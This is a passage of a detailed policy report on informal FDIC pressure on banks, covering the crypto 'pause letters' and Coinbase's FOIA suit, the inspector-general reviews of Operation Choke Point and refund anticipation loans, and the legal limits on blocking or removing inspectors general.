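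The letter of May 2023 comes closest to an exception. A bank planned to open an account where a company would keep the money backing its stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value. The FDIC told the bank not to proceed with "any crypto-asset activity" until the agency said otherwise, which prevented the bank from providing a deposit account to a crypto firm. However, an account holding a stablecoin's reserves carries more risk than one used for payroll, because the company might have to withdraw its deposits suddenly if holders lost confidence and cashed in their tokens together.

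### Two readings of the letters

Coinbase sees the letters as proof of a coordinated campaign. Grewal pointed out that several regional offices had sent similar requests. Caitlin Long, who runs the crypto-focused Custodia Bank, argued that three years is too long to count as a pause and called the letters "functionally cease and desist letters". Hill broadly agreed after reviewing the wider correspondence. Banks that asked about crypto were met with silence, repeated questions or requests to stop, and according to Hill, "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying".

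The FDIC's earlier leaders described their approach as cautious. In 2022 the agency said that crypto activities were changing rapidly and that it had little experience with their risks. It had grounds for concern, since the total value of crypto-assets fell from $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023. Asking a bank to delay an unfamiliar product while examiners study it is a normal part of supervision.

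Grewal also accused the FDIC of hypocrisy. In January 2023 the agency had joined the other bank regulators in saying that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer. But most of the letters concerned what banks could sell or buy, not whom they could serve. Only the stablecoin letter, written four months after the statement, clearly conflicts with it.

The evidence best supports a view between the two readings. The similar wording shows that the FDIC had a common approach, as an agency responding to a new risk should, but not that officials wanted to destroy the industry. However, the requests had no end date, so a bank could remain under an informal ban indefinitely without the hearing it could demand before a formal order. The FDIC could have been cautious and still set a deadline for its answers.

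The letters are not enough to establish whether officials also urged banks to close accounts. History Associates asked for pause letters, and an examiner who wanted an account closed might have telephoned the bank instead of writing. The banks' names are redacted in the released versions, so reporters cannot easily ask the banks what else they heard from officials. The House has asked for unredacted copies.

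### The court and the new leadership

Reyes deserves most of the credit for the release of the 25 letters. The FDIC had twice withheld them in full, and it produced readable copies only after two orders on redactions. This all happened before the change of president on 20 January 2025.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the February release. Hill said it went beyond what FOIA required, and the inclusion of banks that had received no pause letter supports this. But the documents came out two days before a court deadline, and Grewal testified that Reyes had found the FDIC's reading of the request too narrow. Some of the 175 documents would probably have come out anyway. The FDIC's *2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) links the agency's later crypto releases to Hill's commitment to transparency and does not credit the court.

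Hill might have published the pause letters without a lawsuit, since they embarrassed earlier leaders Hill had criticised. In that case, the suit sped up their release by only a few weeks. Coinbase could not have known this when it sued, because the election was more than four months away.

However, new leaders do not always cooperate once a suit is under way. Hill's FDIC contested the challenge to its FOIA practices for most of 2025. The SEC also came under new, crypto-friendly leadership that January, but in March it asked to put its case on hold. Reyes refused, noted that the agency had produced only eight documents by an earlier deadline, and threatened to consider sanctions. The SEC settled for $150,000 in July 2026, according to Volkova's *SEC settles Coinbase FOIA suit over crypto records* (2026).

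The court therefore established that the FDIC could not keep the letters entirely secret, and the new leadership released much of the surrounding correspondence. A better test of these suits would be one seeking the current leadership's own letters. The FDIC's promise in the settlement should help such a suit, although it binds only the FDIC.

### Who can use this route

Suing under FOIA does not require a bank to confront its supervisor. None of the 24 institutions had to break the confidentiality rules or risk its rating, because Coinbase, a company in another industry, made the request. Few companies could do the same. Coinbase is the largest publicly traded crypto company in the United States and could pay lawyers for well over a year before recovering any fees.

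Freedom-of-information suits against the FDIC are rare. The agency processed 1,613 FOIA requests in its 2025 fiscal year. In the year to March 2026, 15 requests were in litigation across five suits, only one of them new. Requesters who do not sue may wait a long time. The agency closed only two of its ten oldest pending requests in fiscal 2025.

A requester also needs to know what to ask for. The inspector general had told Coinbase that the letters existed, what they said and roughly when the FDIC had sent them. A coin dealer whose bank closed the dealer's account after a phone call would have no such information, and there might be no document to find. Even if FDIC staff had discussed the dealer in emails, the agency could try to withhold them under Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations. The frank emails in the Chicago case came from an inspector general's audit and would have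 been much harder to obtain through FOIA.

A court cannot order an agency to release records that no longer exist, though it can punish the agency for destroying them. In September 2025 Coinbase suggested sanctions against the SEC after learning that the agency had deleted a year of its former chairman's text messages. Law360's *History Associates Incorporated v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* describes the deletion as inadvertent.

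Some well-funded suits fail. In 2019 the journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed sued the Justice Department for an independent monitor's 2015 report on HSBC, written after the bank admitted to failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the department had not adequately explained how releasing each part would cause harm. The trial judge then read a redacted version privately.

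In January 2026, more than six years after the suit began, the judge let the department withhold the entire report. The judge found that further redactions could keep useful information from criminals, and that the department had not explained why weaknesses from 2015 would still damage confidence in the bank. But the judge accepted that even partial release could harm cooperation with foreign regulators, who had given the monitor information in confidence. The case is now on appeal. Business groups supporting the government argue in the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) that banks need supervisory records to stay secret.

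The pause letters were easier to release because they were largely an American agency's own requests to American banks. An AI overseer that exchanged test results with foreign governments could use the argument that succeeded in *Leopold*. It could not use Exemption 8, which covers only financial institutions, but it could claim that its records were classified or contained trade secrets. A suit over the federal framework for reviewing AI models may test such claims.

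## What inspectors general found when they looked

Coinbase knew to ask for the pause letters because the FDIC's inspector general had already read them. Exemption 8 keeps examination files from the public, but the agency's inspector general can read a supervisor's letters and emails without asking the bank or a court. The FDIC's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has reviewed three cases of informal pressure, on banks that served payday lenders, banks that made refund anticipation loans and banks that wanted to enter crypto. It condemned the FDIC's conduct only in the refund loan case. The FDIC behaved worse in that case, but the OIG also investigated it more thoroughly.

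### Audits, special inquiries and investigations

Wainstein explains in the Davis Polk letter that the OIG can choose among three types of inquiry. An audit examines a programme, meaning the agency's policies and whether staff follow them. A special inquiry also examines what particular people did. An investigation deals with alleged crimes or unethical conduct. The table's details on special inquiries come mostly from the refund-loan case.

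| | Audit | Special inquiry | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected | Policies, a sample of cases, selected emails | Emails and notes of the people involved, arranged by date | Evidence for or against a specific allegation |
| Questioning | Staff explain how the programme works | Participants describe particular events | Investigators probe a person's own conduct |
| Conflicting accounts | Auditors usually report both | Staff may judge which is credible | Investigators normally try to resolve them |
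| Government auditing standards | Apply | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Typical result | Formal recommendations | Findings for the agency to consider | Referral for discipline or prosecution |

The same complaint can lead to more than one type of review. In October 2014, 35 members of Congress alleged that FDIC officials had abused their authority to force lawful businesses out of banking, and that a senior official had given false testimony about it. The OIG audited the first allegation and gave the second to its investigators. The auditors later reported that the investigation was finished but did not report its conclusions.

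### The 2015 audit of Operation Choke Point

The auditors worked from December 2014 to July 2015. At the FDIC chairman's request, they also examined five current and former officials whom a congressman had accused of letting personal and political views affect their work.

The auditors interviewed 106 current and former FDIC staff, executives at 19 banks, and officials from the Justice Department and state agencies. The FDIC's former head of risk supervision, who held the post until February 2013, did not respond to several requests for an interview. The FDIC supplied more than 423,000 emails, about two-thirds of them from searches concerning the five officials. The auditors could not read them all, so they chose some using their judgement. They read all 7,640 pages that the FDIC had given to a House committee. For each bank in their sample, they read examination reports and correspondence,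 but not the examiners' working papers.

The FDIC Office of Inspector General concluded that the FDIC's part in Operation Choke Point had been "inconsequential to the overall direction and outcome of the initiative". The evidence is fairly strong. Two FDIC staff attorneys handled most of the contact with the Justice Department, and together they recorded about 50 hours on the operation between February and August 2013. They spent much of that time getting access to a database of subpoenaed material, but an FDIC legal executive then told them not to use the database. A Justice Department employee gave them a list of 15 subpoenaed banks, but the auditors found no sign that it reached the examiners who supervised those banks. Senior FDIC executives said they had never discussed the operation with the department, and Justice Department officials gave matching accounts.

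The auditors also tested the FDIC's claim that its list of risky merchants only reflected what the payments industry already believed. They compared the list with the policies of Visa, MasterCard, PayPal, Amazon, eBay and Google. Every type of merchant on the list, except coin dealers and sellers of government grants, was treated as high-risk or had its transactions refused by at least one of these companies. At 14 of the 18 banks whose executives knew about the list, the executives did not think it discouraged them from serving those merchants, but at the other four they did.

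Payday lending was the exception to these reassuring findings. The auditors documented the pressure on the Chicago bank and the warning email from the Atlanta supervisor, and found that both departed from written policy. Among the sampled banks, they found no case of the FDIC pressing a bank to drop any other type of merchant on the list.

Some bankers' accounts are harder to reconcile with that finding. Executives at three banks told the auditors that the FDIC had pushed them to end relationships with payment processors, and executives at two of those banks thought the order had come from Washington. Processors were not on the list, but a bank that drops a processor also stops handling payments for the processor's merchants. The auditors passed these accounts on for the FDIC to consider but did not report whether they were true.

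Two more banks had complained to the FDIC's ombudsman about similar pressure. One said it had changed its charter to escape FDIC supervision after officials pressed it to close processors' accounts. The ombudsman judged both complaints unsubstantiated and, citing confidentiality, did not give the auditors the banks' names. The auditors could read the ombudsman's conclusions but could not question the banks.

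The auditors concluded that none of the five officials had pursued a personal, political or moral agenda. The officials had acted on a "widely-held understanding" that the FDIC's leaders disliked payday lending and services that supported it. Three of the FDIC's six regional directors thought Washington had serious concerns about banks that helped payday lenders, and two of them believed they were expected to get such banks out of the business. The other three thought the business was acceptable if the bank followed the rules.

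The auditors recommended that the FDIC clarify the policy for products other than deposit accounts, check later whether the new approach was working, and define and control moral suasion. The FDIC accepted all three recommendations. It promised to review internally whether staff were complying, and to issue new guidance clarifying that its payday-lending rules did not apply to banks that merely held a payday lender's deposits or lent to it. The auditors noted that management did not discuss in its reply how executives' statements and actions influenced the staff below them. In the Chicago case, that influence mattered more than the written policy, which the regional director had ignored because he believed his superiors wanted the bank out.

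### What the auditors' sample could miss

The auditors' finding about other merchants is based on a review of 23 banks. They first identified 130 banks that met at least one of several criteria, such as a Justice Department subpoena, many returned payments, or a history of dropping payday lenders or firearms customers. They chose 25 for detailed review, then removed two that turned out not to have done business with high-risk merchants. Four of the remaining 23 declined to be interviewed, so the auditors spoke to executives at only 19.

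An invented example shows how easily a sample of this size can miss rare misconduct. Suppose that the FDIC had pressured five of the 130 banks, and that the auditors had picked 25 at random. That leaves 105 banks outside the sample, so the chance that all five pressured banks are among them is

(105/130) × (104/129) × (103/128) × (102/127) × (101/126) ≈ 0.34.

The auditors would therefore miss every case about 34% of the time. With 23 banks instead of 25, the figure rises to 37%. A random sample is much better at detecting widespread pressure, as the next table shows.

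| Banks pressured, out of 130 | Chance that a random sample of 25 misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five pressured banks, the auditors would have needed to examine 58.

These percentages do not apply to the real audit, because the auditors did not choose banks at random but picked them to cover all six FDIC regions and all the criteria. Choosing by judgement can find more misconduct than random selection if auditors go where the warning signs are, but it can find less if, for instance, they spread their effort evenly while the misconduct is concentrated in one region. Wainstein argued that the auditors should have looked at where payday lenders and their banks were concentrated.

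The list of 130 may also have been incomplete. The FDIC did not generally track which of its 4,138 banks served these merchants, so the auditors compiled the list from what officials knew and from their own research. They acknowledged that their results could not be projected to other banks. The sample is reasonable evidence against a nationwide campaign to cut off gun shops and tobacco sellers, but weak evidence that no supervisor ever pressured a bank to drop such a customer.

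### Davis Polk's critique

In late 2018 Representative Luetkemeyer and a group of Republican senators asked the FDIC's chairman, Jelena McWilliams, to take up the matter again. McWilliams hired Davis Polk, whose lawyers studied the audit, held two long meetings with OIG staff and read some documents from payday lenders' lawsuit against the FDIC. In May 2020 they reported that they still had "an unclear understanding" of how the FDIC had treated banks that served payday lenders.

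They traced most of the audit's weaknesses to the decision to conduct an audit at all. Wainstein gives three apparent reasons: auditing standards make a report look more legitimate, the OIG routinely answers requests from Congress with audits, and its staff knew of no allegations of individual wrongdoing when they began. The last reason does not fit the auditors' own account, because the October 2014 letter from Congress accused officials of abusing their authority and accused one of them of lying. The OIG sent the alleged lie to its investigators, but it could have opened a special inquiry into the other allegations.

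The lawyers' more specific criticisms were about how the auditors gathered and weighed evidence:

- **Email.** The auditors searched the emails with the search function built into Microsoft Outlook, which is not designed for reviewing hundreds of thousands of messages. The payday lenders' court filings mentioned relevant emails that did not appear in the audit report.
- **Interviews.** Audit interviews tend to be a chance for staff to explain a programme. Executives denied discussing Operation Choke Point with the Justice Department, but the lawyers saw no sign that anyone had asked them whether they promoted pressure on banks in other ways.
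- **Conflicting testimony.** The auditors did not decide whether to believe the Chicago regional director, who recalled a senior official ordering plans to end payday business, or the official, who denied it.
- **Informal agreements.** At the time, the OIG had no technical means of searching the FDIC's informal agreements with banks, some of which might have included a promise to drop a customer.
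- **Legal reasoning.** The auditors concluded that the FDIC had acted within its broad powers, but the lawyers found no written legal analysis to support this.

The conflicting testimony is the most serious of these, because it bears on whether the pressure came from the top. The Chicago director said the official had given the instruction to the regional directors as a group, so there should have been other witnesses. The auditors interviewed all six people who were regional directors in 2015, although some may not have held the post at the time of the meeting. The auditors reported these directors' general impressions of what Washington wanted, but not whether anyone else remembered the instruction.

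The criticism that the auditors missed emails is weaker than it looks, because they may have read those emails and left them out of the report. Davis Polk could have settled the question by checking the auditors' search terms, but the OIG would not provide them.

The OIG also withheld the list of people whose emails it had searched, the written search procedure, the list of people interviewed and the interview notes. It cited confidentiality and its own independence. Davis Polk offered to accept redacted copies of some documents, which would have protected confidentiality, but the OIG replied that disclosure would still affect its independence. It declined to suggest changes to Davis Polk's letter for the same reasons.

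Both reasons have some merit. FDIC employees who criticise their superiors to an auditor need to know that the superiors' lawyers will not read the interview notes, and Davis Polk was working for the head of the agency under review. If an agency could inspect its watchdog's files whenever it disliked a report, auditors might write with that in mind. But the OIG withheld even its list of search terms, which would have revealed little about any witness. Without that list, outsiders could not judge how thorough the search had been. An independent reviewer, such as another agency's inspector general, could have checked the files without showing them to the FDIC.

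Davis Polk concluded only that it could not rule out further cases of pressure. It did not establish that the auditors had missed any particular case, and its lawyers did not report interviewing any bankers or examiners themselves.

### The 2016 inquiry into refund loans

During the audit, the auditors came across the FDIC's campaign against refund anticipation loans, which were not on the list of risky merchants. They thought the campaign resembled the conduct Congress had asked about, and in August 2015 the OIG decided to review it separately.

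This time its staff focused on a few people and a short period. They reused summaries of 166 interviews from the audit and interviewed 25 people, including several who had attended a crucial meeting. They searched the FDIC's email archive by name and date, then requested more messages where the account had gaps. They also read a retired official's handwritten notes. From these sources they could reconstruct some days hour by hour.

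In February 2008, after consumer groups complained to Sheila Bair, then chairman of the FDIC, about one bank's loans, she asked staff, "Why are we allowing these RALs [refund anticipation loans]?" That summer, officials talked another bank out of offering them. In 2009, staff considered sending people to pose as borrowers at tax preparers' offices and asked FDIC lawyers how to make the project "non-FOIAable". They apparently never carried it out.

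By early 2010 the FDIC had asked all three of its banks that still made the loans to plan to stop making them. The auditors called them Banks A, B and C. Examiners had criticised how Banks A and B managed the loans, but had found no weak controls at Bank C before the FDIC wrote to it.

Washington officials pressed field staff to lower two of the banks' ratings that year and had the text of the examination reports changed. The Internal Revenue Service was about to stop telling lenders whether it would withhold a taxpayer's refund to cover other debts, which would make the loans riskier, so the FDIC asked the banks how they would manage the added risk. When an initial review suggested that two banks' plans could control some of it, Washington officials narrowed the question and asked again. They then rejected the plans, and had apparently decided to do so before the review was complete.

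FDIC lawyers warned in January 2011 that a formal case against Bank A on safety grounds had an extremely high risk of failure, but the agency brought one anyway. Bank A wanted to buy failing banks, and an official told its chief executive that the bank could not bid unless it first agreed in writing to stop making the loans.

The worst conduct occurred over a few days in February. At 10:26 on the morning of Friday 11 February, an FDIC supervisory attorney emailed Bank B's lawyer that another bank had settled. The attorney acknowledged that this was not yet public and said the purpose of sharing it was "to facilitate settlement". Bank C's parent company, which traded on the Nasdaq, did not announce its exit until 4:20 that afternoon. Before that announcement, the attorney assured colleagues that the hints to Bank B's lawyer had included no confidential information, which the emails showed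 to be false. The OIG referred the disclosure to the SEC, because someone could have traded on it, and told the Justice Department about the referral.

On Monday the attorney told Bank B's board that Washington would bring "the full force of the Corporation" against the bank unless it agreed at once to give up the loans. One person at the meeting recalled the attorney saying "bombs will drop", and another recalled "bombers in the air". The board gave in that evening. The next day, an official who had argued by email for a tougher outcome told a colleague to "[d]elete this", but the OIG's staff found the messages five years later.

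One FDIC employee at the meeting considered looking up the whistleblower rules, but decided that a complaint would achieve nothing because officials in Washington wanted the bank out of the business.

On Tuesday the FDIC sent about 400 examiners to 250 tax preparers in 36 states. It had planned to examine preparers who worked with any bank that still refused to quit, and by then Bank A was the only one. Bank A's management complained that this was retaliation and that the same attorney had threatened its lawyer by phone. Bair asked managers to look into the complaint. Two days later, the head of the consumer protection division replied that staff had "no reason to believe" anyone had made threatening statements.

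That official later told the OIG that he or she had learned of the attorney's behaviour at Bank B only months afterwards. The OIG's staff challenged this account, whereas the auditors had not challenged the accounts they heard in the Chicago dispute. A subordinate who had helped draft the reply to Bair already knew about the meeting with Bank B and had been in the room during the phone call. The OIG thought it "implausible" that the subordinate had not told the division's head about it.

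All three banks had stopped making the loans by April 2012. Bank A settled in December 2011, paid a $900,000 penalty and promised never to return to the business. The attorney's supervisor said the attorney had received a stern warning, but the OIG found no written record of it. The OIG did find a record of a $1,350 award to the attorney that December, partly for work on the examination of the tax preparers.

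### How the FDIC defended itself

The FDIC's head of risk supervision and its general counsel rejected most of this. In the reply that the FDIC Office of Inspector General published with its summary, they argued that the loans could cost borrowers more than 500% a year and that thousands of shopfront tax preparers sold them with little oversight. They added that examiners had raised concerns since 2004, that headquarters was entitled to correct ratings that gave too little weight to poor management, and that a risk of losing in court did not mean a case lacked a legal basis.

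The officials also defended the visit by 400 examiners, who had found violations. Bank A had coached tax preparers' staff and given them scripted answers to examiners' questions. Outside companies had been able to transfer as many as 4,300 Social Security recipients' accounts without the customers' knowledge or consent. The officials admitted that one former employee, then new to the FDIC, had been "overly aggressive", and pointed out that these events had happened more than five years earlier.

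The OIG said that the reply had not changed its view of the facts. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Banks A and B had real weaknesses and the FDIC also bullied them. But what examiners found in 2011 cannot explain why the FDIC had asked the banks to leave the business a year earlier. The defence is weakest for Bank C, because the FDIC asked it to leave before anyone had found poor controls there.

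The FDIC's board was more conciliatory in March 2016. It promised to review how staff used moral suasion, how employees could report improper orders, and what a bank could do if a supervisor misused power. It also agreed to examine complaints contained in appeals that the FDIC would not formally hear. That change would have helped Bank A, whose appeal had lapsed when the FDIC filed formal charges. The board hired outside lawyers to advise on whether anyone should face discipline.

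The OIG published only the summary because it considered the full report too sensitive. A House committee later posted a redacted version of the full report. The 2015 audit report had already quoted some of the attorney's threats to Bank B, but neither that report nor the summary mentioned the award that followed.

### The 2023 report on crypto

The OIG's review of the pause letters was an evaluation, which examines a programme much as an audit does but follows separate professional standards. OIG staff set out to assess whether the FDIC had a strategy for dealing with the risks of crypto-assets, not whether officials were trying to keep banks out of the industry.

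According to the FDIC OIG's *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), the FDIC planned in 2021 to tell the public which crypto activities were permissible for banks, but decided in 2022 to learn about the risks bank by bank instead. In April 2022 it asked all its banks to report any crypto plans and promised feedback "in a timely manner". By January 2023 it knew of 96 banks that were involved in crypto or interested in it.

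The FDIC sent some banks pause letters, but set no timetable for answering the banks and did not define when a review would end. The evaluators also found that the FDIC was asking banks to wait before it had finished assessing how serious the risks were.

Some banks had received no feedback by August 2023, while others had given up their plans or left FDIC supervision. The OIG removed the number of banks in each group from the published report at the request of FDIC management. Coinbase's lawsuit later established that 24 institutions had received letters.

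The evaluators warned that the uncertainty created a risk that the FDIC "will be viewed as not being supportive" of banks involved in crypto. They mentioned the industry's claim that regulators were cutting crypto firms off from banks, but only as an example of this perception. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog agency criticizes FDIC approach to crypto supervision* (2023) likewise presented the report as a criticism of unclear guidance.

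The bankregblog post *FDIC IG Report Provides New Details on FDIC's Approach to Crypto* was blunter. The blogger, a self-described crypto sceptic, found it easy to believe that some banks had foolish plans, but asked whether "ghosting" them was the best way to tell them so. The blogger also doubted that the FDIC saw any risk in being known as unsupportive of crypto.

The FDIC accepted the OIG's two recommendations, to plan its risk assessment and to clarify how it gave banks feedback. It promised to finish by 30 January 2024 and to issue an internal memorandum with instructions for setting expected response times. These steps addressed the delay but not motive, which the evaluators had not examined.

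### Why the results differed

The three reviews examined different conduct, so their verdicts need not match. In the refund-loan case, senior officials in Washington directed a campaign against three banks. The payday-lending pressure was more scattered, and some of it came from regional staff guessing what officials in Washington wanted. The pause letters were polite requests about a new and volatile product.

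The type of inquiry still made a large difference. The same office produced the audit and the refund-loan inquiry five months apart, and the inquiry reused the audit's interview summaries. The auditors had already described the attorney's threats to Bank B, but they had not reported the leak of Bank C's decision, the false assurance about it or the misleading reply to Bair. Staff on the inquiry found these by following individual people from one email to the next. However, because the inquiry was not an audit, the OIG made no formal recommendations and could only ask the FDIC to report what it would do.

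A special inquiry also needs evidence to follow. During the few hectic days when the refund-loan campaign peaked, lawyers and managers in several cities were emailing one another. The Chicago director remembered an instruction that was supposedly given aloud in a meeting, and the auditors cited no email about it. Closer questioning might have shown who was right, but the meeting had taken place four years earlier, and the six people might have remembered it only vaguely.

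The reviews also took very different lengths of time to appear.

| Event | Report | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the Chicago bank, February 2013 | September 2015 | 2 years 7 months |
| Threats to Bank B, February 2011 | February 2016 | 5 years |
| First pause letter released, March 2022 | October 2023 | 1 year 7 months |

The most revealing report came out in February 2016, too late to help the banks it concerned. The attorney had left the FDIC more than four years earlier, and the loans had ended. The crypto report revealed the least about officials' conduct, but some banks were still waiting for an answer when it appeared, so its recommendations could still help them.

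An inspector general could get both speed and depth by starting with an audit and opening a special inquiry as soon as two officials gave incompatible accounts of an order. Under this rule, the Chicago director's account would have triggered an inquiry in 2015, when the office could still have asked the other people at the meeting what they had heard.

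## Who can block or remove an inspector general

The FDIC's chair cannot stop an inquiry by the agency's inspector general, but the president can remove the inspector general. The Treasury secretary, whose department includes the OCC, can stop some inquiries by the Treasury's inspector general. The Federal Reserve's chair appoints the Fed's inspector general.

### Appointment, access and removal

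The Inspector General Act of 1978, now part of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, set out the basic design. The president appoints the inspectors general of the main departments and agencies, with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation". The leaders of other bodies, such as Amtrak and the Federal Reserve, appoint their own. Inspectors general work under the general supervision of the agency's head, who normally may not prevent an audit, investigation or subpoena.

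The U.S. Code gives inspectors general timely access to all of their agency's records, unless Congress has passed a law that expressly limits that access. They can subpoena banks and other outsiders, but not federal agencies. If agency staff unreasonably refuse a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the agency's head, but this does little good if the head ordered it.

Inspectors general must also keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of problems. If an inspector general comments that the president's budget would seriously hamper the office, the president must pass that comment on to Congress.

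The president may remove an inspector general for any reason but must give both houses of Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" in writing at least 30 days beforehand. The same notice rule applies to inspectors general whom agency heads appoint, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

Congress tightened the rules on removing and replacing inspectors general after President Trump removed several in 2020. Trump gave notice before removing the permanent ones, but the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* notes that the reason he gave was always a loss of "confidence". He also replaced acting inspectors general, whom the Act did not protect. In 2022 Congress required detailed reasons for removals and restricted who could fill a vacancy. The deputy, or someone the inspector general has named in writing, now takes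 over. The president can instead choose an experienced official from any inspector general's office, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

Presidents could also put an inspector general on leave instead of removing them. Presidents must now usually give 15 days' notice before doing this, and generally cannot do it during the 30 days before a removal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

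### Agency heads who can stop an inquiry

GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) lists six agencies whose heads can block an inspector general's inquiries despite the ban on doing so: the Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve. The CIA's director has a similar power under another law. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* gives the energy secretary a narrower one.

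The Treasury secretary can direct inspector general inquiries that need access to certain kinds of sensitive information. The secretary can also stop such an inquiry after deciding that stopping it is necessary to prevent disclosure or "significant impairment to the national interests". The secretary must give the inspector general written reasons, and under the U.S. Code the inspector general has 30 days to send a copy to congressional committees.

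| Official | Information that the inquiry must involve | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury secretary | Criminal investigations, undercover operations, confidential sources, market-sensitive policy deliberations, intelligence, or serious threats to national security or protected people | Inspector general forwards the secretary's reasons within 30 days |
| Attorney general | Investigations, undercover operations, confidential sources, intelligence or serious threats to national security | Inspector general forwards the attorney general's reasons within 30 days |
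| Defense secretary | Operational plans, intelligence, some criminal investigations or serious threats to national security | Inspector general reports the action |
| Federal Reserve chair | Market-sensitive policy deliberations, or serious threats to national security or protected people | Inspector general forwards the chair's reasons within 30 days |
| Energy secretary (can only deny access) | Restricted nuclear information and intelligence | Secretary explains to the inspector general within 7 days; inspector general tells Congress within 30 more |
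| CIA director | Any, if "vital national interests" require it | Director gives reasons to the intelligence committees within 7 days |

An inquiry into an examiner's call about one payday lender would not fit any of these grounds well. An inquiry into pressure on banks over crypto might, because an agency head could argue that it would expose market-sensitive policy deliberations. The Treasury secretary could therefore try to stop such an inquiry at the OCC, and the Fed's chair could try to stop one at the Fed, but the FDIC's chair could not stop one at the FDIC.

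A secretary could block an inquiry into their own conduct, because the grounds for blocking one depend on what the inquiry would reveal, not on who is under suspicion. Congress would learn that the inquiry had stopped, but nobody would have to finish it.

Congress made an exception for the IRS by barring the Treasury secretary from using this power against the inspector general who oversees it. That is a useful precedent for any other agency that a president might want to use against opponents, including one that oversees AI.

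### Offices with no inspector general

The White House has no inspector general, and neither do the offices around it, such as the National Security Council, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Some small agencies, including the Office of Government Ethics, also lack one.

If a presidential aide called a bank to complain about a customer, no inspector general would have authority over the aide. If the aide called the FDIC instead, the FDIC's inspector general could read the agency's emails and question its staff. The inspector general could ask the White House for its records but could not subpoena them.

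This gap would weaken the JAWBONE Act. The bill relies on inspectors general to check whether agencies log their contacts with companies, but the White House science office, which would run the log, has no inspector general.

### The removals of January 2025

By most counts, President Trump removed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term. *The Administration’s Latest Attack on Oversight*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, puts the number at 18. The inspectors general received two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Trump had not given Congress notice or case-specific reasons.

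Eight of the removed inspectors general sued in February. Their case went to Ana Reyes, the judge in Coinbase's FOIA suits. The government argued that the Inspector General Act did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before removing an inspector general, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*.

Reyes ruled on 24 September that Trump had obviously broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). To be reinstated, they needed to show irreparable harm, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her finding that losing 30 days in office did not qualify. Even if they got their jobs back, the president could give proper notice and remove them a month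 later.

This reasoning makes the notice rule hard to enforce. The 30-day notice gives Congress time to object, but the lawsuit depended on harm to the officials who had lost their jobs. Senators had asked the president for the missing notice and reasons, and Reyes noted that they had received no response, CBS News reported.

Reyes postponed deciding whether the plaintiffs could seek other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court ruled in a larger case on the president's removal power. After that decision, in July 2026, the judge told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

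By September 2025 Trump had nominated replacements at five agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one, at the Department of Veterans Affairs. His nominee for the Labor Department was Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. The Act requires presidents to choose inspectors general without regard to party, but in practice only the Senate can enforce this rule.

### Pressure through budgets

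The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains the staff of inspectors general and publishes their reports on Oversight.gov. In September 2025 OMB refused to release the council's money for the coming fiscal year. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council* quotes an OMB spokesperson as saying that inspectors general had become "corrupt" and "partisan" and in some cases had "lied to the public". The council said it would stop its legally required work and furlough 25 permanent employees, according to The Hill's *Collins, Grassley call on White House budget office to unfreeze oversight funding*.

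Little of this money came directly from Congress. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the council planned to spend $22.5 million, of which $1.85 million, or about 8 per cent, was a direct appropriation. The rest was to come from training fees and contributions from 72 inspector general offices. OMB could therefore disrupt a service that those offices largely funded.

Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), asked OMB for an explanation and urged it to reverse its decision. Congress also resisted cuts to individual offices. *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver* (Bogardus, 2026) reported that a spending package moving through Congress in January kept funding roughly level for the inspectors general of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy and Interior departments.

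### The FDIC and the Federal Reserve

Jennifer Fain has been the FDIC's inspector general since December 2023. In 2026, FDIC OIG's *About Us* page listed the posts of deputy inspector general and head of audits as vacant. If Fain left while the deputy's post was empty and she had not named a successor in writing, nobody would take over automatically, and the president could then choose someone from another inspector general's office.

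The FDIC's chairman appointed its inspector general until Congress gave that power to the president in 1993. Since then the post has lacked a permanent holder for about eight years in total, including more than three years after Jon Rymer resigned in 2013. The office issued all three of its reports on informal pressure during such gaps: the payday-lending audit in 2015, the refund-loan report in 2016 and the crypto report in 2023. A temporary leader can evidently publish criticism of the agency, but one who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to offend the president. A president who wants a weaker inspector general's office can also leave the post empty.

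Fain's office still criticises the FDIC in public. In 2026 it warned that the loss of about 20 per cent of the agency's staff in a year might hamper supervision, as American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* (2026) reports. The warning took some independence, because the staff cuts were administration policy. An inquiry into whether the agency's leaders had pressured banks for political reasons would be a harder test of that independence.

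The Fed's chair appoints its inspector general, who also covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two-thirds of the Fed's board must agree to remove the inspector general. In June 2025 Jerome Powell, as chair, appointed Michael Horowitz, who had been the Justice Department's inspector general.

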